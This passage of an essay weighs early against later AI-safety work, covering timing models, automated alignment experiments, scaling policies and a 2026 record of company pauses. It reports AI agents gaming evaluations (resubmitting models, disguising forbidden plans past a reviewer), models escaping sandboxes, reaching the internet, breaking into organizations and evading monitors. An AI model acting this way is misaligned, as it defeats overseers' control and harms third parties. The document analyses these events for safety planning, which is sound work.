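In 2014, Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and the last row uses that ratio. So the answer depends at least as much on how well researchers can aim early work as on the probability of a jump. Some warning would also raise the threshold. If researchers could still achieve half of the later benefit after a jump, early work would be the better choice only if the probability of a jump were above two in seven.

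In this example, an "early jump" means any rise that arrives before the later work is finished. This includes a smooth but unexpectedly steep rise, so an early jump is more likely than a true discontinuity. One in seven is between the two rough base rates calculated earlier from AI Impacts' data, 0.2% and 17% over 21 months.

A funder can also split the money. Suppose returns diminish, so that half the budget buys about 71% of the full effect (the square root of one half). Spending half the money early then cuts the risk by 42%, and spending the other half later cuts the remaining risk by a little under 50%. The total reduction is 71% if no jump comes and 42% if one does.

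| Chance of an early jump | All early | All later | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 70% | 71% |
| 10% | 60% | 63% | 68% |
| 14% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
| 30% | 60% | 49% | 62% |
| 50% | 60% | 35% | 57% |

The even split is the best of the three until the chance of an early jump reaches 38%. Beyond that, a split weighted toward early work still does slightly better than spending everything early. At a 50% chance, putting 80% of the money into early work cuts the risk by 61%. But the advantage of splitting the money depends on diminishing returns. If half the money bought only half the effect, the even split would cut the risk by 55% at most, and spending everything early would always beat it.

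### Building the field or doing the research

Ord's main reason for delay was what he called near-sightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or how best to deal with it. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may later find that another risk was greater, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more.

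Other kinds of work, such as changing the direction of a field, training people or making an organization more efficient, do more good the sooner they happen. Ord thought growth could matter even more, because an hour spent recruiting others early on might produce a hundred hours of work later. He judged it quite plausible that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much early as late. Surveys of experts at the time gave a median date of 2040 or 2050 for roughly human-level AI. He therefore recommended that people concerned about such risks put more of the next decade's effort into building up the field, and leave more of the specific research to the decades after.

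He made exceptions for early technical research that shows whether a risk is credible, or that earns the subject enough academic respect to attract many more researchers. He valued this research for those effects rather than for its results.

On Ord's schedule, the decade for building the field ended around 2024, and specific research should now be taking a larger share of the effort. His argument is also weakest if AI capability jumps early. Money spent on recruitment produces results only after the recruits have trained and done some work, so an early jump reduces its value more than the value of finished research.

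Cotton-Barratt made a related objection in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). Many people will be able to work on risks that arrive late, but only those working today can work on risks that arrive early. If extra work brings diminishing returns, the neglected early scenarios deserve more effort than their probability alone would suggest.

He compared two cases, AI of roughly human level arriving within 20 years ("soon") and arriving 20 to 70 years away ("later"). When nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how hard a problem is, he argued, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the work done. One more unit of work then adds a chance proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work the problem will ever receive. The value of a unit aimed at the soon case, relative to one aimed at the later case, is

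(p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon)

where p is the probability of the case and n measures how relevant today's work would be to it. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Although his colleagues thought the soon case less than a quarter as likely, work on it came out about three times as valuable, mainly because the later case would attract ten times as much work.

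That model leaves out Ord's point about growth, so Cotton-Barratt built a second one in which today's work increases all future work proportionally. The advantage of a neglected problem then depends on how little work people have done on it so far. The median for that advantage was a factor of 3, and 0.22 × 3 gives 0.66, which puts the later case ahead by a factor of about 1.5. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

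The individual estimates varied so widely that the medians are not very informative. For the first model, multiplying the lowest answers to the three questions gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that the two cases were of similar value, that neither should be neglected, and that the field was perhaps doing too little for the soon case. He also noticed a bias against working on unlikely risks, which still applies to preparing for a jump. A 1% chance may justify the work, but in most of the other 99% of cases the risk will look in hindsight as if it had never existed, and few people want to spend twenty years on something that will probably look like a waste.

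Near-sightedness is the most uncertain quantity in the break-even example. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* describes his plan to estimate it from past predictions of how people would deal with coming challenges. More recently, Ord has also argued from uncertainty about dates in *Broad Timelines*. He thinks there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty should shape the community's whole portfolio of work.

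### How fast to spend the money

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) address this question with a mathematical model. A single funder holds all the money set aside for AI risk, which they estimate at $4 billion. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers. The rest grows by 20% a year at first, and the rate eventually falls to 8.5%.

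If the funder spends x on research in a year and R is the stock of useful research so far, the stock changes by

x^0.3 − 0.03R

The second term reflects research going out of date. The exponent of 0.3 means that doubling the spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research. To do ten years' research in one year, the funder would have to spend about 2,150 times as much that year (10^(1/0.3)). Rushing research at the last minute is therefore very inefficient, but waiting gives the money time to grow.

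Research and influence combine into a level of preparedness, S. If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the probability that it goes well is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S0)))

This is an S-shaped curve, and l and S0 represent how hard the problem is. The program searches for the spending plan that gives the best chance of success across all possible arrival dates, with a discount of 2% a year for other catastrophes. The next table shows the approximate share of capital that the best plan spends each year between 2022 and 2030.

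| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–7% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3%. If the problem was of medium difficulty and the median date was 2030, the best plan did 39% better than spending a constant 4%. Timing hardly mattered if the problem was hard and the median date was 2050, since the best plan then did less than 2% better.

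The best rate of spending now is higher if the discount rate is higher, and lower if the money grows more slowly. It is much higher for a funder with much more money, because that funder can reach the steep part of the success curve right away. A funder who can't get near that part before AGI arrives may do better to save and hope AGI arrives late.

Cook and Corlouer also used the model to estimate roughly how much warning is worth. They added a "fire alarm", a period in which funders know that AGI is coming and can spend part of their savings on last-minute work. Compared with no alarm, six months of warning raised the value of the outcome by 36% and a year raised it by 56%. They assumed that money would buy very little research during the alarm. A sudden jump in capability would remove this period, but even with the alarm, waiting was not attractive, because the alarm raised the best spending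 rate.

None of this tests the argument from serial research time. Cook and Corlouer call research "serial" if it gets more expensive as it accumulates, which is different from requiring a minimum number of years. They found that spending should rise if research is either highly serial or highly parallel, but did not explain the serial result.

The program's roughly 40 adjustable parameters are guesses, and Cook reports that he sometimes spent no more than five minutes on one. When he replaced the single guesses with ranges, the best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year, lower than most of the rates in the table but still above what funders were spending. The model also leaves out safety research that other people pay for, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness. More than half of the total wealth behind their $4 billion figure belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX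 collapsed the following month, which shows that money saved for later work may not be there when it is needed.

A second model separates resources that grow, such as skills and trust, from direct work that soon goes out of date. If the median date is 2040 or 2050, the funder should put no more than about 3% a year into direct work. This agrees with Ord, and it means that advice to spend more now is not the same as advice to do more technical research now.

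### The case for waiting

In OpenAI's 2018 measurements, the system that could use the largest batches was one that played Dota 2. A safety researcher who expected dangerous AI to resemble game-playing agents would have prepared for the wrong kind of system, since the general-purpose systems that followed were language models. The same could happen again. Cook and Corlouer guessed that if AGI arrives in 2050, 1% to 30% of the research on 2022's language models will still be useful.

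Some questions also can't be answered until better systems exist. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* points out that people can't interpret the features learned by small networks trained on handwritten digits, but can mostly interpret those learned by large networks trained on photographs. Anyone who tried to interpret neural networks too early would have concluded that it was impossible. Early research can even do harm if studying more capable systems means building them sooner.

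The strongest reason for waiting is that AI may soon do the research itself. A hundred people working for five years produce 500 person-years of research. If a company can run 100,000 AI researchers of similar quality, they can do the same amount in less than two days, provided the work can be done in parallel. Almost everything that people do now would then be a negligible part of the total. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues that the easier and more useful goal is to build AI that safely does this research at the level of top human experts, and that it was a mistake to ask how hard it would be for humans alone to make superintelligence safe. He also expects that any AI capable of escaping human control would be capable of such research, so there should probably be a period when people can use AI for the research before any AI is able to escape.

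This raises the break-even point. If automated research could cut the risk by 95% and early human work could cut it by 60%, early work would be the better choice only if the chance of an early jump exceeded 37%. If early work is worth a tenth as much as later work, the break-even point is again 90%.

But the plan needs a period in which AI is good enough to do the research and not yet dangerous, and a jump would shorten or remove that period. Carlsmith counts lack of time among the most serious ways the plan could fail, even after someone has built a safe automated researcher. The plan also depends on people being able to tell whether the research is right.

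### What automated researchers have done

Some kinds of safety research no longer need to wait. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 agents to train bad behaviour out of small open models. The researchers chose ten failures, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

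For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it. Another copy of Opus 4.8 then checked the code. If the code passed, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program ran three to five safety tests on the result. For each test, the program calculated the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method had closed. The method's score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that failed to improve on any one test scored zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions did not count. Agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the tests as training data.

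The top-scoring method improved the model on all ten failures, measured by a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers, with 2.5 years of experience on average, to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents did no better when they started from a human idea. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for the researchers.

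This does not show that the agents are better researchers. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents also left much of the problem unsolved, closing only 23% and 29% of the gap in two repeat runs on flattery with the full system.

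A more realistic test used a weaker model to improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early Opus scored 65% on simulated conversations designed to bring out all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, with full training, scored 72%.

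Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Others imitated the format of the tests in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods reported in the paper came from cheating, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The experiment also shows how much automated research depends on earlier human work. On flattery, 98% of the agents' methods built on an approach that researchers had published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%, though this comes from single runs. People had also built the tests beforehand, and the agents needed several for each failure because training against only one did not improve results on others. If nobody had learned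 to measure a failure, the agents would have no tests to train against.

### Checking research that no test can score

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the hardest parts of safety research have no such tests. Someone eventually has to judge from all the evidence whether the next AI system is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. Researchers can't safely test this by giving the system a chance to do serious harm, so they rely on indirect measures and have to decide how much weight to give each. Human judgement is systematically flawed at this task.

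Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, expect automated research to contain errors that reviewers miss even if the AI researchers are not scheming. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. AI researchers may also make mistakes that no human would, such as giving a file a name from which the model can infer that it is being tested. And because copies of one model share weights and training, they are likely to make the same errors.

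Suppose a company starts with even odds that its new model is scheming, and ten AI-written papers each report a result twice as likely from an honest model. The probability of scheming falls to about 0.1% if the papers are independent, but only to about 33% if all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption and so count as one piece of evidence. A company that mistakenly treated the papers as independent could therefore be far too confident that its model was honest, even if every paper was correct on its own terms. Chen and colleagues' experiment has a mild form of this weakness, since Opus 4.8 checked the code of other copies of Opus 4.8.

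The two papers are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose failures that people can measure, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues when warning that their own results may not extend to research that is hard to check. Carlsmith is more hopeful about such research. He suggests first automating research that experiments or formal proofs can check, and using large amounts of it to develop better ways of evaluating conceptual work.

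Even so, someone has to establish that these methods work before relying on them, and a sudden rise in capability could leave no time for that. Early human effort is therefore most useful for finding failures, building varied tests for them and learning how to judge work that people can't easily check, because automated researchers would otherwise have no reliable guide in these areas. It is much less useful for developing a new way to reduce flattery in today's models, because agents can already search for one in two days.

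### What became of the research of 2016–2018

The safety research under way when OpenAI made its appeal gives some idea of how well early work can apply to later systems. Its clearest success is learning from human preferences. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. By the argument for waiting, these were the wrong systems to study, but developers later used the same method to turn language models into assistants. Llama 2-Chat's training included over 1.4 million human comparisons, according to Chen and colleagues, whose own agents used a method derived from it in 95% of their methods against power-seeking.

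The benefit of the early start is harder to judge. Assistants that follow instructions are valuable products, so companies would probably have developed something similar anyway. Ord warned that this can happen with early work. The method also relies on people recognizing good behaviour, and Bowkis and colleagues expect that to fail on the hardest tasks.

Descriptions of safety problems have stayed relevant. In 2016, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others listed reward hacking among the concrete problems of AI safety. Reward hacking happens when a system exploits a flaw in its goal instead of doing what people want. It was also one of the ten failures in Chen and colleagues' experiment ten years later.

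Three proposals from 2018 addressed work that people can't judge directly. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Iterated amplification breaks a hard question into easier ones that AI systems help to answer, and recursive reward modelling uses AI assistants to help people evaluate other AI systems. Amodei co-wrote the amplification paper the same year OpenAI published its post on parallel training. In 2026, Bowkis and colleagues still count this family of methods among the leading candidates, but say it is unclear whether they work for safety research. The proposals assume that a person can judge each small part correctly, and they offer no good way to combine uncertain answers whose errors are related. Geoffrey Irving, who led the 2018 work on debate, co-wrote the 2026 paper.

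Eight years without a proven method could mean that this research needs a lot of serial time, in which case starting in 2018 was right and perhaps late. It could also mean that the work began too soon to make progress. In 2018, researchers studying debate had no AI systems that could argue well in words, so they tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. Systems that can argue about research now exist, and Bowkis and colleagues propose testing oversight methods on finished research projects whose answers people know but the AI systems do not.

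## How early must work on misuse and rules of use begin, and how much warning is there?

Some work on responsible use can start years before a dangerous capability exists. Legislators can give a regulator the power to inspect AI models, and the regulator can hire people who know how to test them. But developers can't finish a filter against misuse until they have the model it is meant for, because they need to know what the model can do and how attackers will try to get round the filter.

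When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. Outside testers needed the finished system to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. They spent over 1,000 hours looking and found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

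Anthropic did not yet know which biology requests were too dangerous to allow. Its strongest models were better than AI models built for protein research at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, so it diverted most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, and planned to narrow the filter later.

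### Releases take weeks and laws take years

In February 2019, two months after its post on parallel training, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages, while outside researchers studied how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. The delay gave them a real system to study, but when the full model came out in November, OpenAI reported that it had not yet seen strong evidence of the misuse they were preparing for.

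Tests of Claude Mythos Preview revealed the danger before its release. Early signs during training worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before staff could use it widely. The model then found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave it only to partners who would use it for defence. Nine weeks later, the company judged its safeguards good enough to offer the public a model of the same class.

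OpenAI's capability levels show how little time can pass between warnings. In the company's Preparedness Framework, "High" means a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" means it could open new ones. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, and first declared one Critical in September.

Legislation is much slower. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, without duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added those duties during negotiations, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, takes effect in January 2027.

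| Case | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | announcement, February 2019 | release of the full model, November 2019 | under 9 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | internal use, 24 February 2026 | release to selected partners, 7 April | 6 weeks |
| Public model of the same class (Fable 5) | internal use of Mythos Preview, 24 February 2026 | general release, 9 June | 15 weeks |
| OpenAI's cyber levels | first High model, February 2026 | first Critical model, September 2026 | 7 months |
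| RAISE Act | introduction, March 2025 | taking effect, January 2027 | 22 months |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | proposal, April 2021 | power to enforce, August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |

The figures for Mythos Preview start from internal use, so they leave out whatever Anthropic learned during training. But legislatures move so much more slowly than companies that such details don't matter. If a legislature had begun work when OpenAI reported its first High model and moved as fast as New York, its law would take effect in December 2027, 15 months after the first Critical model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree.

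Legislators can avoid part of this delay by granting general powers early and leaving the details to a regulator. In the EU, for example, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and restrict it without a new law for each capability. Companies' own policies can also serve as drafts for legislation. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, voluntary safety frameworks became a foundation for the EU's rules, the RAISE Act and California's SB 53.

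### Acting on measurements instead of forecasts

A company that cannot predict when a dangerous capability will arrive can decide in advance which measurements it will act on. It needs a testing interval (how much a model may improve before the next test), a capability threshold (the level that requires stronger safeguards) and a safety margin (how far below that level the company starts to act).

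Suppose the company tests again whenever effective compute has grown by a factor of k. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, and testing and building safeguards together take t years, the margin has to be at least

k × g^t

The next table uses a fourfold testing interval, one month of testing and the growth rates from the earlier discussion of software progress. The last column adds the 15 weeks between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, as a rough measure of how long new safeguards take.

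| Growth in effective compute per year | Time between tests | Margin for testing alone | Margin for testing and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 10 months | 4.6× | 7× |
| 10× | 7 months | 4.8× | 9× |
| 50× | 4 months | 5.5× | 17× |
| 250× | 3 months | 6.3× | 31× |

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for testing models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, with a sixfold safety margin. By this calculation, that left enough time to test models at most plausible rates of growth, but not enough to also build safeguards. If effective compute grew 50-fold a year, allowing time for a law that takes 22 months would require a margin in the thousands.

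A jump in capability just before a test is due multiplies the necessary safety margin by the size of the jump. Suppose a model passes its test, and the dangerous level is at six times its effective compute. If progress is steady, the company tests again at four times the effective compute, which is still below that level. But if a new method brings a tenfold gain just before the company reaches fourfold growth, the next model it tests will have nearly 40 times the effective compute of the last one, more than six times the dangerous level. Even Mythos Preview's lead over Anthropic's earlier trend would exceed the fourfold growth between tests, since it amounts to roughly a fivefold gain if effective compute grows 50-fold a year.

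Testing during a training run protects against jumps that come from a bigger run, because the model passes through the intermediate levels as it trains. It does not cover later gains, such as those from better tools or prompts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also required the company to test after six months of such improvements. It used calendar time because the company had no precise way to measure their effect.

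A trigger that fires too late is still useful if the company tests the model before anyone uses it, because the company then learns about the danger while it can still keep the model to itself. But it has lost the time it meant to use for preparation, and can regain that time only by withholding the model.

Legislators prefer to use training compute because it is easier to check than effective compute. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. If software became ten times as efficient each year, a developer in August 2026 could match a 10^25 FLOP model from August 2024 with only 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but only after someone has noticed their capabilities.

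Capability thresholds have a different weakness, because someone has to think of each capability in advance. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, but listed cyberattacks only as a subject for "ongoing assessment". The July 2026 version has no cyber threshold either. Anthropic acknowledged that its policy had not required it to withhold Mythos Preview.

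Thresholds also depend on tests that are hard enough. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic had to rely more on trends and its staff's impressions. Late in the process, it also found mistakes that could have led it to underestimate the model.

### Anthropic's policy before and after the rewrite

Anthropic has weakened its automatic triggers twice, in October 2024 and in February 2026. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post about the first revision, quotes the wording of the 2023 testing rule. The last column is based on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

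| | 2023 | October 2024 to February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to test or report | after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even during training, and every three months | after a fourfold rise or six months of other improvements | a risk report every three to six months, and an analysis of any significantly more capable model at release |
| Safety margin | sixfold | informal forecasts | no fixed number |
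| If safeguards are not ready | pause | restrict use, and pause training of equally capable models | delay required only in certain competitive situations |

Anthropic said it made the 2024 changes because testing every three months had left its teams too little time to improve the tests, and because it thought the science was too immature to justify an exact margin. The critical post objected that "routinely" checking whether a test was due was weaker than promising a test at least every six months.

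The 2026 rewrite changed the purpose of the policy. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse. In other cases it may pause but doesn't have to. In a personal essay, *responsible scaling policy v3*, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky points out that the company could always revise its commitments, and had always warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments.

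This makes the policy less useful against a jump in capability by a company in a close race, which is when the company would lose most by pausing. The reporting rules are also looser than a fourfold trigger, since effective compute that grows 50-fold a year grows sevenfold in six months. If Anthropic uses a much riskier model only internally, it has 30 days after recognizing the risk to publish an analysis, and the model can be in use during that time.

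Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to define a trigger based on acceleration. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed only if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI capabilities advance twice as fast as expected and twice as fast as in any earlier extended period without much help from AI, with automation as a plausible cause. "Twice as fast" means two years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grew ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a steady overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

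That clarification soon mattered, because METR published a study in November which found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. If METR was comparing actual progress with what people would have achieved alone, the result does not cross the threshold. Anthropic would then have no obligation to act until the overall trend steepened as well, although the study suggests that AI already contributes a great deal.

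### What happened when companies stopped

In 2026, companies repeatedly paused training or withheld models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports the first of OpenAI's pauses, and the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes the second. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents that preceded Anthropic's delay.

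| Date | Company | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | withheld Mythos Preview from general release | its cyber abilities in tests |
| August | OpenAI | paused frontier training and moved resources to safety | an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | paused training of its most capable models | a research model had reached the internet |
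| 28 September | OpenAI | halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | researchers' concerns about unauthorized behaviour |
| 30 November | Anthropic | announced that it had delayed pretraining from November to January and paused general release of new frontier models | no specific incident |

During its September pause, OpenAI moved frontier training into offline environments. According to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, it also had its strongest models attack the new defences. The models broke out of sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had used. It reported that they had found no easy route to the internet that hid their activity from its monitors.

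However, the September incident came a month after OpenAI announced its first pause, so the earlier improvements had left a serious gap. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, found new weaknesses earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

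Companies were also slow to notice or disclose what had gone wrong, and a company can't pause in response to an incident it hasn't noticed. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a cybersecurity test, and Google disclosed it in September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and discovered that Claude had broken into three organizations. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

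Anthropic's November delay was different because no incident prompted it. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes Amodei as saying the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The company fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the delay. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

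These pauses were short. At its recent pace, the ECI frontier advances only about 0.4 points in 11 days and 1.6 points in six weeks.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. This would reduce the number of model generations per year only from 3 to 2.7 if training runs take four months, but from 26 to 13 if they take two weeks. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, which would leave only three to five generations a year with two-week runs. Older models could keep working during the wait, so the rule would slow how quickly each advance feeds into the next but wouldn't stop automated research.

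### Was it late action or late preparation?

On a hopeful reading, 2026 showed that companies can act late and still succeed. They stopped within days or weeks, repaired their systems and kept some models back before a catastrophe happened. Some of the work also could not be done until the new models existed. For example, OpenAI's agents found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its developers had corrected the underlying error in February, but nobody knew then that it was dangerous, and they had not released a new version. Earlier AI systems might have missed the flaw too.

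More of the evidence fits the opposite reading, that preparation came too late. OpenAI could have cut its training systems off from the internet before its agents attacked anyone, because doing so did not require a more capable model or any new theory. Anthropic's 18,000 vulnerabilities suggest a similar backlog of security work. At both companies, ordinary security work could have started years earlier, but it had to compete with the development of new models until public incidents changed the priorities.

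The companies also had time to react because the damage was limited. If the first serious incident had been irreversible, pausing afterwards would not have helped. Mythos Preview is better evidence that late action can work, since Anthropic withheld it based on tests before release. But Anthropic had already been using the model internally for six weeks before the limited release, and a misaligned system could do damage first during internal use.

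All of these pauses were voluntary and expensive. Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut, and Amodei acknowledged that holding back models had been costly. He called for a federal law that would require risk assessments before training and internal use, as well as before release. The law would also block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A few hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. If Congress took up a law like Amodei's in January 2027 and moved as fast as New York did, the law would take effect in November 2028.
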